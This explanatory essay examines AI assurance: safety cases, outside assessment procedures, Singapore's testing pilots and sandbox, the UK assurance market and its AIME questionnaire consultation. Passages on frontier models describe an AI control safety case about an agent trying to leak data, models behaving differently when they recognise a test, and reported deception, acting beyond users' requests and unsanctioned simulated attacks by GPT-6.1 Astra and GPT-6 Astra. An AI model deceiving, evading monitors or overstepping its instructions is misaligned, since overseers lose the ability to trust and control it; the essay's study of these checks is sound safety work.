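In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. Preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest.

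*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, limits a case to five kinds of argument step and prefers steps in which the sub-claims logically guarantee the claim. It also requires the team to search systematically for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For the screener, one defeater would be "the home address reveals ethnic group". The team must show that the defeater is false, change the system so that it no longer applies, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The finished case records the defeaters and the responses, so a reviewer can see which objections the team considered.

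Searching for defeaters improves on a case that contains only supporting evidence, but people who overlooked a danger when writing the claims can overlook it again when writing the defeaters. On the Nimrod, the shared belief that the aircraft was safe would have weakened both the claims and the defeaters. The search is more useful when someone with no stake in the release does it.

Evidence that assurance cases help reviewers find faults is mostly testimony. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), written for NASA, draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It lists seven claimed benefits, with evidence and counter-evidence for each. These findings show what experienced people believe about assurance cases. Testing those beliefs would still require an experiment in which some reviewers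 receive a case, others receive the same evidence as a plain report, and both groups look for faults that the researchers have planted. Such a trial would be cheap by the standards of safety engineering, and it would also show whether a persuasive diagram makes reviewers less critical.

### Can a case have a confidence score?

A manager who has to sign a case will probably want to know how confident its writers are in the top claim. Suppose that claim needs ten sub-claims, and the writers are 95% confident in each. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the sub-claims are independent, 95% if one shared cause would make them all true or all false together, and 50% at worst. The writers usually don't know how the sub-claims are related, and the 95% figures are themselves judgements.

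*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another method, "Baconian probability", which reports how many of the identified doubts, or "defeaters", have been resolved. A case with nine of ten resolved scores 9|10. Confidence should rise as each doubt is resolved, but the method does not define by how much. A team that has settled one doubt but left a serious one open can therefore raise its score from 1|2 to 9|10 by adding eight trivial doubts and dismissing them.

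In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined the proposals for calculating confidence. Proponents had usually offered an example in which their technique gave a plausible answer, and had rarely run experiments or checked past cases. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and advised against relying on these techniques to approve critical systems without more validation.

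Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, and their method assesses how strong the positive argument is, whether the defeaters have been answered, and how serious the remaining doubts are. Some numbers do belong in a case, such as the bound of about 1% on the screener's reading failures, which comes from a calculation whose stated assumptions a reader can check. A score for the whole case has no such basis, so the manager would do better to ask which open doubt is the most serious.

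### Cases for general-purpose models

AMLAS starts from a known system in a known environment. There is no such starting point for a general-purpose language model, because the same model may screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions. Researchers who write safety cases for such models therefore tend to start from a severe outcome, such as a major cyberattack, and argue that the model won't cause it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause the harm, controls around it would prevent the harm, the model can be trusted not to cause the harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for the model's safety.

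Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) worked through an argument of the second kind in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. Their example is an AI agent that a developer uses internally and that might try to leak data. A red team builds versions of the agent that do try, and tests them against the safeguards in a copy of the workplace. The case rests on three claims: that the red team drew out the agent's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer cautiously estimated the real risk from the results. One possible defeater of the second claim is that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

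*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case about cyber misuse. The case claims that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. It also lists a defeater, a recorded doubt about the evidence for that claim, but leaves open whether to fix the problem or accept the risk. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim fails if a significant doubt can't be removed or reduced. But the method sets no threshold for "significant", so developers have to propose one. The company that wants to release the model may therefore also decide how much doubt is too much.

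OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection that include training the model to behave well, isolating it during research, adding blocking safeguards, and monitoring. To turn this list into an argument that the system is acceptable, a developer would have to show that the layers don't all fail in the same situation. For example, a model that conceals its intentions might defeat both the alignment test and the monitor.

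### When the model keeps changing

A case covers one version of a system. At 600 applications a month, the employer would need 14 months to collect the roughly 8,500 that could settle the second sub-claim. The supplier of a bought model might replace it several times in that period. The employer could run stored applications through each new version, but people would still have to update the evidence, recheck the doubts and approve the case again. If they couldn't keep up, they would have a convincing argument about a version that the employer no longer used.

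One response is to design the system so that the argument depends less on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2025 that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, such as a machine-learning model, they should surround it with something they can assure strongly, for example a guard that checks each output.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), published in October, turns a related idea into a formal framework for safety-critical engineering. In this framework, a team divides a workflow into small units and assigns each to one of five arrangements.

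| Arrangement | How the team accepts the work | What the arrangement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | A program checks every AI output against a written specification | Accepted outputs meet the specification, if the checker is sound |
| Statistical gate | A score must pass a threshold set with labelled examples | With stated confidence, errors among accepted outputs stay below a target |
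| Human judgement | An authorised person accepts an AI draft, or does the work with AI advice | A named person released the work, which may still be wrong |
| Established tool | Existing software does the job, since AI would add nothing worthwhile | No AI output replaces the tool's |
| No AI | Usually, people do the work | No AI output contributes |

The team also records the requirement, the evidence the arrangement needs, and what happens if an output fails. It is allowed to use AI in a unit only once that evidence exists.

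The deterministic gate answers part of the objection about cost, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. The team can change the model and keep its evidence about the checker, whereas it has to recalibrate a statistical gate after any material change to the model. For the screener, a program could check that the software extracted every section of a CV. But no program can determine from one rejection whether the screener treats two groups alike, so the team has to renew the fairness evidence with each version.

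Tan also derives a condition under which AI with a gate does at least as well as the process it replaces. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that the gate accepts, and *q* the old process's error rate on those same cases. Let *η* be the share of accepted outputs that break the written specification, and *γ* the share that meet the specification but not the real requirement. If rejected cases go to a fallback that performs as well as the old process would have, then

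improvement in the success rate ≥ *a* × (*q* − *η* − *γ*)

Suppose the gate accepts 80% of outputs, the old process got 5% of those cases wrong, *η* is 1% and *γ* is 2%. The success rate then rises by at least 0.8 × (5% − 1% − 2%), or 1.6 percentage points. If *γ* is 5%, the bound falls to −0.8 points, and the team can no longer rule out a drop in the success rate. *γ* measures the gap between a requirement in words and the test used in its place, and formal approval of the specification does not make it zero. Tan notes that *γ* may be impossible to estimate exactly.

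The demonstration is a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Later, the calculated stresses were within their limits, but there was not enough evidence of mesh convergence. Such calculations divide a part into small pieces, and engineers trust the result only if it barely changes when the pieces are made smaller. Because Tan had fixed the criteria beforehand, acceptable stresses alone did not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer. The screener's inconclusive ratio should be treated the same way. Tan tested the method on a single example and does not claim that it makes a whole workflow dependable.

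### A release that the evidence stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

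The reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, calls it a delay. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI dropped the release but will build later versions from the same base model while it works on the failings.

Alignment tests could therefore stop a finished product, even when stopping it hurt the company. The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to a competitor. OpenAI had prepared for such decisions with the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, for which it describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Stopping a release takes less argument than approving one, because a single failed requirement is enough to stop it, whereas approval depends on every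 claim in the case.

Jain named the failings, but the press accounts give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed. Jackson says OpenAI made the right decision but objects that the decision was left to OpenAI, given how much a company gains from having the best model on the market. On the day of the announcement, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

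## What can an outside assessor find that the builders cannot?

A company's own staff can examine every part of its AI system, but their employer has a stake in the result. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient but usually has much less access to the system.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a well-known internal audit procedure in *Closing the AI accountability gap*. Auditors from inside the company but outside the product team follow a system through its development in five stages. They establish what the product is for and whom it might harm (scoping), find out who is involved and how the team works (mapping), gather documents such as model cards and datasheets (artifact collection), and look for failures, including with hostile inputs (testing). Finally, they weigh the risks and write a report with a plan for fixing them (reflection). Throughout, they compare the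 team's decisions with the company's stated principles.

These auditors can ask for training data or an unfinished model and raise a problem before release. But the company employs them, writes the principles they apply and controls what happens to their report. Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with hypothetical products, such as a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, so their paper contains no findings from a real audit.

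### A procedure for outsiders

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for assessors outside the team and tried it on two real systems. They required the procedure to examine both how a team built a system and what the team produced, cover every role and lifecycle stage, give the assessor clear instructions, end in specific recommendations, and be backed by evidence that people can use it and that it works.

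The assessor first finds a named person for each role, from leaders to the people the system affects. A responsibility matrix, a grid of roles against stages, shows how involved each role was at each stage, so the assessor knows whom to question about what. The published matrix is blank because involvement varies between systems.

Interviews follow, with different questions for each role. Leaders explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers explain how they chose their metrics and handled missing data. End-users describe how they turn the output into a decision, and for the applicant screener, their answers could be the most revealing. If a recruiter said that nobody opens the rejected applications, the assessor would know that the human review in the company's written procedure doesn't happen.

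The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents, and then grades the system on a maturity matrix. The matrix has 41 topics. The assessor grades each one twice, using the interviews to grade the process the team followed and the collected material to grade the outcome. One topic is how the organisation responds when the system causes harm:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
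| Lagging | The team has no plan | Nobody can detect harm or turn the model off |
| Basic | The team has a limited plan, which may leave out turning the model off | A way to restore the old version exists, but perhaps nobody has tested it |
| Intermediate | The plan covers the likeliest and most damaging situations | Alerts are automatic, and named people have tested the way back |
| Industry-leading | The plan covers a wide enough range of situations | Alerts also arrive in real time, and logs record incidents and decisions |

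The report gives one of four grades to each stage and to the whole system.

| Overall grade | When the assessor gives it |
|---|---|
| 1. Inadequate access | The assessor could not see enough to rate some topic |
| 2. Below baseline expectations | At least one rating is "lagging" |
| 3. Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest rating is "basic" |
| 4. Meets best practice | Every rating is "intermediate" or higher |

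The lowest of 82 ratings therefore decides the overall grade. This stops a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average, but it also lets any topic set the grade, so a team that failed to document one stage gets the same overall grade as a team that has no way to turn off a harmful model.

The rule also magnifies small errors of judgement. Suppose a system deserves "intermediate" on all 82 items, and the assessor rates each item one level too low 2% of the time, independently. The chance that the system gets the top grade it deserves is 0.98⁸², or about 19%. Even with a 1% error rate, the chance is only 44%. The report template also includes the ratings for each topic, which are more informative than the overall grade, and recommendations that the assessor takes from the description of the next level up.

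### Two pilots and six experts

Two of the researchers carried out the pilots. The first system tagged business documents for a private firm with more than 1,000 employees, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed a designer, a developer, a person who had both developed and deployed the system, and a leader. The second system, still in testing, was meant to improve how a large public agency allocates housing assistance. Three people who had designed, developed and deployed it took part, along with one leader and three end-users. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

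The tagging tool had started with pressure from senior management. The project's leader described the "aggressiveness" of the business in wanting to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tool. According to the designer, the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

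At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about stages long past.

The researchers learned all this from people who had built or used the systems. The designer already knew that nobody had asked for the tagging tool, and the leader already knew why the business had wanted it. The outsiders contributed by asking everyone the same questions and comparing the answers. Employees may speak more frankly to a stranger than to a colleague who reports to the same boss, but an internal auditor might have heard the same things. Kim and colleagues say that an organisation's own staff could use their materials too, but nobody ran an internal assessment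 of the same two systems for comparison.

The pilots also tested only half of the procedure. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documents from either organisation, so they lacked the material that the outcome ratings are supposed to be based on. Applied strictly, the grading rules would give both systems a 1 for inadequate access, but the published findings don't include a grade for either.

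The researchers used interviews from the first pilot to help design the matrix and then applied it to the same system, so that pilot was not a fresh test. The second pilot, for which they revised the interview questions, is the better test, but they interviewed nobody in need of housing. An end-user who worked with such people doubted that they would understand the questions at all.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say a real test of effectiveness would be a randomised study, lasting years, of whether organisations that act on the recommendations improve their systems more than other organisations do. They also advise organisations with little money to bring in an assessor before they start building, since an early interview with users might have saved the cost of the tagging tool. This is a sensible inference from that tool's failure, but both pilots assessed work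 already done, so neither tested this advice.

The six experts came from financial services, a car manufacturer and a non-profit. The researchers found them through their own contacts and gave each a short presentation of the procedure. Most thought it sound and easy for professionals to learn, but one repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Three wanted changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as adding a role for the "integrator", the engineer who builds the screener on a bought language model. Two thought assessors would make few errors, while three expected errors because assessors differ in skill or judgement or would not know in advance what information they needed.

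The lawyer who doubted the whole idea could not "fathom any organization" they had worked for submitting to outside assessment, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently lack incentives to submit to it. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI testing.

### Seventeen products in Singapore

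The Singapore pilot covered the half that Kim and colleagues missed. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Testing took place in March and April 2025. The foundation required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the product. Testers had to examine the whole application, not only the model inside it, and run technical tests rather than check whether the deployer had followed a process.

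AI Verify Foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of these were trial versions or open only to a limited group of users. The testing firm Fairly examined MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, SoftServe examined a hospital's summaries of medical reports, and Advai examined CheckMate's service for checking scams and online claims. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and 12 of the 17 had a human in the loop.

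The deployers first named the risks that mattered most to them, and the pairs chose some to test in the time available. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with industry rules, and harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products open to the public. They mostly built test sets for each product, and many added hostile prompts or simulations of unusual cases. They relied mainly on human reviewers and language models to mark the results.

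Deciding what to test proved harder than running the tests. There were too many possible risks, and no deployer had a suitable set of test data ready. Ten testers used their own software, and AI Verify Foundation reports that it was difficult to install inside a deployer's network in a few weeks. Testing could still go ahead if the application accepted outside connections or the deployer sent out anonymised records. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the product used for testing before release.

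The organisers put most emphasis on human experts, whom they found essential at every stage from designing tests to interpreting results. A testing firm can count the facts missing from a summary of a medical report, but it takes a doctor to recognise that one of the omissions could kill the patient. The people with this knowledge often work for the deployer. An outside tester who depends on them for the list of risks, the test cases and the marking may share their blind spots. If the maker of a hiring tool never mentions disabled applicants, a tester who keeps to the agreed list will not find out how the tool treats them.

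The pilot shows that outsiders can test live products within a couple of months, and it produced practical advice on how to do it. But it offers little evidence of what outsiders find. The executive summary doesn't give the number of faults that testers discovered, or how many of them the deployers already knew about or later fixed.

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. Two of the latest 13 pairs involved systems much like the applicant screener. Asenion tested impress.ai's hiring agent, and AIDX tested the job-matching signal on the recruitment site Jobstreet.

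Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay between the deployer and the tester. Participants publish their methods, difficulties and the effort involved, but don't have to publish the results. Regulators see results only by agreement, and a participant can keep regulators out altogether. These terms make companies more willing to take part, but they also prevent an applicant rejected by a tested hiring tool from finding out how the tool performed in testing.

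### Independence and access

The clearest claim that outsiders find what builders miss concerns the most advanced models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK's AI Security Institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in such models before release. Developers already test these models heavily, so the finding suggests that a second team with different skills is worth having. However, their source is the annual report of the government department responsible for the institute, and they do not say how many of the flaws the developers had already found.

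The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. An assessor who relies on goodwill can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and may hesitate to publish a finding that would annoy the company.

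Less prominent assessors have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The UK government distinguishes levels of access to a system, from documents alone to its inner workings. The applicant screener illustrates the difference (the findings here are invented).

| What the employer shares | What an assessor could find | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Nobody is responsible for appeals | Whether the documents describe what people do |
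| Inputs and outputs | The screener selects one group less often | Why it does so |
| Training data | "Qualified" means "interviewed by past recruiters" | How strongly the model relies on that pattern |
| The model itself | The home address affects the score | Whether recruiters ever overrule the result |

A company may refuse an assessor access because its training data is confidential or because every extra person with access is a security risk. Some companies don't know what an assessor needs, or have never kept the relevant records. If a company bought its model, only the supplier can grant access to the model or its training data.

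One technical remedy is a secure environment where the assessor can run tests but can't take away the data or the model. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this. The British government also wants guidelines on what a client should share for each kind of assessment. These would help a willing client who doesn't know what to hand over, but a client with something to hide could ignore them. The assessor's main defence would then be to say so publicly. Kim and colleagues' lowest grade is useful here because it lets the assessor record a refusal as a result.

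### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In most current arrangements, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. In Singapore's sandbox, AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testing firms for free, but a firm may charge the deployer, particularly if the firm has already done one free test. Public money may cover part of the fee. The foundation says openly that it expects testers to use the sandbox to find customers.

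An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

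The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the random assignment, the pay or the repeat measurements mattered most. A lenient verdict is harder to expose in AI assessment because there is no agreed measurement to repeat, which is a reason to expect the problem to be at least as bad for AI. None of the actions in the British roadmap changes who chooses or pays the assessor.

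Buyers could prompt more assessments by demanding evidence before they sign. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly do this. This may answer the sceptical lawyer, since a company that would never volunteer for an assessment may accept one to win a contract. Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) adds that evidence several buyers can reuse would save them and their suppliers money. But an employer with a supplier's report would still need someone to check the selection rates among its own applicants.

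### Who checks the assessors

Someone who hires an assessor needs a way to tell whether the assessor is good. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to provide this. An official body could certify individual assessors, certify the process behind a particular service, such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. The government decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Methods are still changing, and certifying one of them might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

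On 18 May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit companies that test AI. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), a news report carried by the country's Economic Development Board, describes it as the first in Asia. Six companies had expressed interest by then, including PwC and four others that took part in the 2025 pilot. The AI Verify Foundation says in *AI Tester Accreditation* that accredited firms have shown competence within a stated scope, and warns that this does not guarantee the safety of the systems they test. The foundation also introduces testers to clients and wants the market to grow, so it has an interest in finding testers competent.

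A qualification or an accreditation gives a buyer some protection against an incompetent assessor, but neither directly measures how many faults an assessor finds. Medical laboratories are tested more directly. An organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows and scores their answers. A similar exercise for AI would give several testing firms the same application, with known faults in it, and compare their reports. It would also show whether two firms reach the same verdict, which testers in the Singapore pilot wanted standards to ensure. Including the application's own developers among the teams would come close to showing whether outsiders find more faults.

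### The British market and its new consortium

In a roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government counts over 524 companies in the country's market and estimates that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. These figures depend on a broad definition, since the government also estimates in the roadmap that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms. Firms that specialise in third-party assessment are a relatively small part of the market. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

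The government admits that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Some courses and certificates for assessors exist, but none come from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Employers struggle to find people who combine technical skill with knowledge of law, risk and a particular industry. Research for the roadmap also found that good auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that assurance firms mostly train their own staff.

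The main result so far is the BCS-led AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Within a year the consortium is due to deliver the code of ethics and skills framework that the roadmap called for, a process for registering assessors, requirements on access to information, and recommendations on data standards and the profession's development. An industry group led by techUK advises it.

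The roadmap also promised an £11 million innovation fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In its programme for an event on 28 September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has already opened a Centre for AI Measurement as part of the scheme. The centre's call for evidence, which ran until 9 October, was to help decide which testing problems it would tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

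The government that wrote the roadmap has left office, and Andy Burnham is now prime minister. The signs that its plans have survived come mostly from the organisations carrying them out. Buckley, who works for techUK, wrote on 30 November 2026 that delivery was "well underway", and pointed to the consortium and the measurement centre, but she did not cite a commitment from the new government to the rest of the plan. The consortium's first products are due by about June 2027, and certification of individual assessors is meant to follow.

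## What happens when a proposed framework is put to outside groups?

Governments and researchers often show a draft framework or tool to outsiders. They may run a consultation, where people give their views on the draft, or a pilot, where people apply it to real systems and report what happened. The two methods can produce different verdicts on the same draft, because someone may find a question in it clear and sensible but still be unable to answer it.

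Britain and Australia each tested a draft tool in late 2024. The British government consulted the public on a questionnaire about managing AI, heard mostly praise, and then decided not to publish it. The Australian government had 21 agencies try a draft assessment on their own projects, heard about some serious obstacles, and revised the draft. By 15 December 2026, agencies must implement a new requirement to assess the impact of certain uses of AI, and they can use the finished tool to meet it.

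### What each method can reveal

| Method | What outsiders do | What the drafters can learn | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Read the draft and answer set questions | Unclear terms, missing topics, clashes with existing rules | Whether anyone can complete the tool, and how long it takes |
| Workshop | Discuss the draft together | Why people disagree, and which changes both sides would accept | The views of people who stay quiet or have no invitation |
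| Expert interview | Hear about the draft and answer questions one at a time | Detailed reasons, including doubts about the whole idea | Where a beginner would get stuck |
| Pilot | Apply the draft to their own systems | Time, missing information, steps that stall, changes to projects | The objections of organisations that would never take part |

Interviews can bring out objections that a pilot would miss, such as the lawyer's doubts about Kim and colleagues' whole idea of outside assessment. Organisations with such doubts don't volunteer for pilots.

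Pilots are better at exposing faults that readers easily miss. In DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, a web version of the British draft, the instruction under question 5.1 sends anyone who answers yes back to question 5.1. A user who answered yes would notice the mistake at once.

### The British questionnaire

DSIT, the British government's technology department, wrote AI Management Essentials (AIME) because many organisations found the existing standards and frameworks hard to navigate. It was mainly for small firms and start-ups, though any organisation could use it. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), the tool was for assessing how an organisation manages AI, not for evaluating a particular AI product.

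DSIT reviewed the literature, chose three prominent frameworks, and turned their common themes into questions. According to CIPL (2025), a data-policy think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, the three were ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management; the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute; and the EU's AI Act.

The questionnaire had ten sections. The table shows one shortened question from each, with invented answers for an employer whose tool for screening job applicants runs on a purchased language model.

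| Section | One of the questions | The employer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI system record | Do you keep a record of the AI systems you develop and use? | Yes |
| AI policy | Does your policy help users judge whether AI suits a task? | Yes |
| Fairness | Do you have clear definitions of fairness for systems that directly affect people? | Yes, equal selection rates |
| Impact assessment | Do you document your systems' potential impacts? | Yes |
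| Risk assessment | Have you defined conditions under which you would stop using a system? | Yes |
| Data management | Do you train or adapt your own systems using data? | No, so skip the next four questions |
| Bias mitigation | Do you have records of the full extent of the data used to train systems you bought? | No |
| Data protection | Do you assess high-risk uses of personal data? | Yes |
| Issue reporting | Can employees, users and outsiders report concerns? | Yes |
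| Third-party communication | Do you give interested parties technical documentation? | For some systems |

The employer could answer yes to every fairness question even if its screener had a selection ratio of 0.75. The questions were about whether an organisation had definitions, ways to detect unfairness and regular reviews, and the results of those checks did not affect the answers.

The bias section had a different problem. An organisation that answered "no" when asked if it had records of a supplier's training data would skip the next question, which was about checking bought systems for bias. It would therefore miss DSIT's note to that question, which suggested asking the supplier for the results of bias audits, including audits of the system's decisions. The organisation could do this without seeing any training data.

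### Three pilots and three workshops

In the year before the consultation, DSIT tested a prototype in three pilots with industry organisations. It then held three workshops, one with regulators and policymakers, one with government departments, and one with small firms reached through techUK, the technology trade association. DSIT revised the tool during this process, but the guidance doesn't include the pilot organisations' names or findings.

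This is a pity, because a few firms that buy their AI would have exposed the problem with bought models. Suppose four in five such firms have no records of the training data. The chance that three picked at random would all have records is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Either the pilots included too few of these firms, DSIT added the question afterwards, or it heard the complaint and kept the question anyway.

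ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), the accountancy body's response to the draft, supports the first explanation. ICAEW thought the tool suited small technology firms, which already understood AI terms, and suggested that this might reflect whom DSIT had consulted earlier. Most small firms use AI models rather than build them. A workshop that recruits through a technology association tends to attract firms that find the vocabulary easy.

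### What 65 responses contained

DSIT consulted the public on the draft from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025. It asked 16 optional questions and analysed 65 responses, 61 submitted through an online form and four by email. Staff read every answer and sorted the comments into themes. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the government's reply, reports those themes.

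A response could represent one person or many. The law firm Cripps gathered 49 people from large companies, small firms and educational institutions, about half of them qualified lawyers. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six BCS members. ICAEW's response included the experience of small firms that had tried the questionnaire.

The vast majority of respondents found AIME valuable, and most thought its structure was sensible. They also liked DSIT's plan to turn it into an interactive decision tree, which would show users only the questions that follow from their earlier answers. But they raised three main problems.

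Respondents said that people without AI expertise would struggle with some of the language. ICAEW noted that DSIT had suggested a chief technology officer or AI ethics officer might fill in the form, although few small businesses have either. Some BCS members thought the questions about data and bias assumed too much knowledge of AI. One also objected to the title because a small business owner might expect "AI Management Essentials" to explain how to adopt AI and find a compliance list instead.

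Organisations that buy AI often can't see how a supplier trained or tested it. CIPL thought the question about training data was "generally unlikely to be answered affirmatively". Participants in Cripps's group reported that many suppliers won't provide information about bias in their systems. ICAEW said a small firm may not even know that a product it uses contains AI.

Many respondents wanted different paths for organisations of different sizes and roles instead of a single form. Almost all participants in Cripps's group agreed that the first questions should establish what kind of organisation was responding and how it used AI. The draft already let organisations that don't develop AI skip four questions about data, but not the questions on bias.

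Simpler wording would solve only the first problem. A small firm can't produce records that its supplier keeps private, however clearly DSIT phrases the question. CIPL suggested asking whether the organisation had reviewed whatever documentation was available. A buyer could answer that, but might be able to say yes after reading only a supplier's brochure. Under ICAEW's suggestions, suppliers would do more of the work. They could share their own answers to AIME or commission independent assurance reports that all their customers could use.

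### Reading the tool and trying it

Respondents disagreed about how difficult AIME was to use. CIPL found the language plain and the questionnaire easy to use. CIPD's *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, from the professional body for human resources, also calls it clear and easy to understand. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, did not think it overly burdensome. But the small firms that tried it for ICAEW said that completing it effectively would be difficult and unrealistic, and they doubted the benefits would be worth the effort.

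DSIT had told respondents that they could comment without completing the questionnaire. This made it easier to take part, but it also meant that the praise could have come from people who had only read the draft. The small firms probably knew less about AI than the think tank and the researchers, so their harsher verdict may be due to inexperience as well as to trying the tool. But they were also closer to the tool's intended users.

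The trials also produced the best evidence in AIME's favour. A couple of ICAEW's small firms that had never thought of having an AI policy said they would now consider one because they had worked through the questions. This is a small effect, and only an intention, but it is what DSIT hoped for.

DSIT caused some confusion by publishing only the tool's questions for consultation. It planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions. Respondents asked for practical recommendations, which DSIT already intended to provide. Responsible AI UK asked to see the scoring and recommendations because it could not evaluate the whole tool without them.

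### Easy answers or reliable ones

Many of AIME's questions had yes-or-no answers. ICAEW warned that these could give businesses "a false sense of assurance", since a firm with a poor process could give the same answer as a firm with a good one. Responsible AI UK made a similar point about fairness, which has so many meanings that almost anyone could tick yes.

Cripps's group worked out how a careful organisation might even get a lower rating. Suppose one firm uses a few AI systems and takes a single step against bias in all of them, so it can answer "yes, for all". Another firm takes many steps but covers only most of its systems, so it has to answer "yes, for some". If DSIT had scored "all" above "some", the second firm would have received the lower rating despite doing more.

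Most of the group thought that yes-or-no questions oversimplified the subject and encouraged people to game the ratings. A sizeable minority wanted to keep them, accepting some wrong answers in exchange for a form that many beginners would use. One participant, who ran a small business, liked the format but asked "why would I bother with it?" because AIME offered no certificate to show customers.

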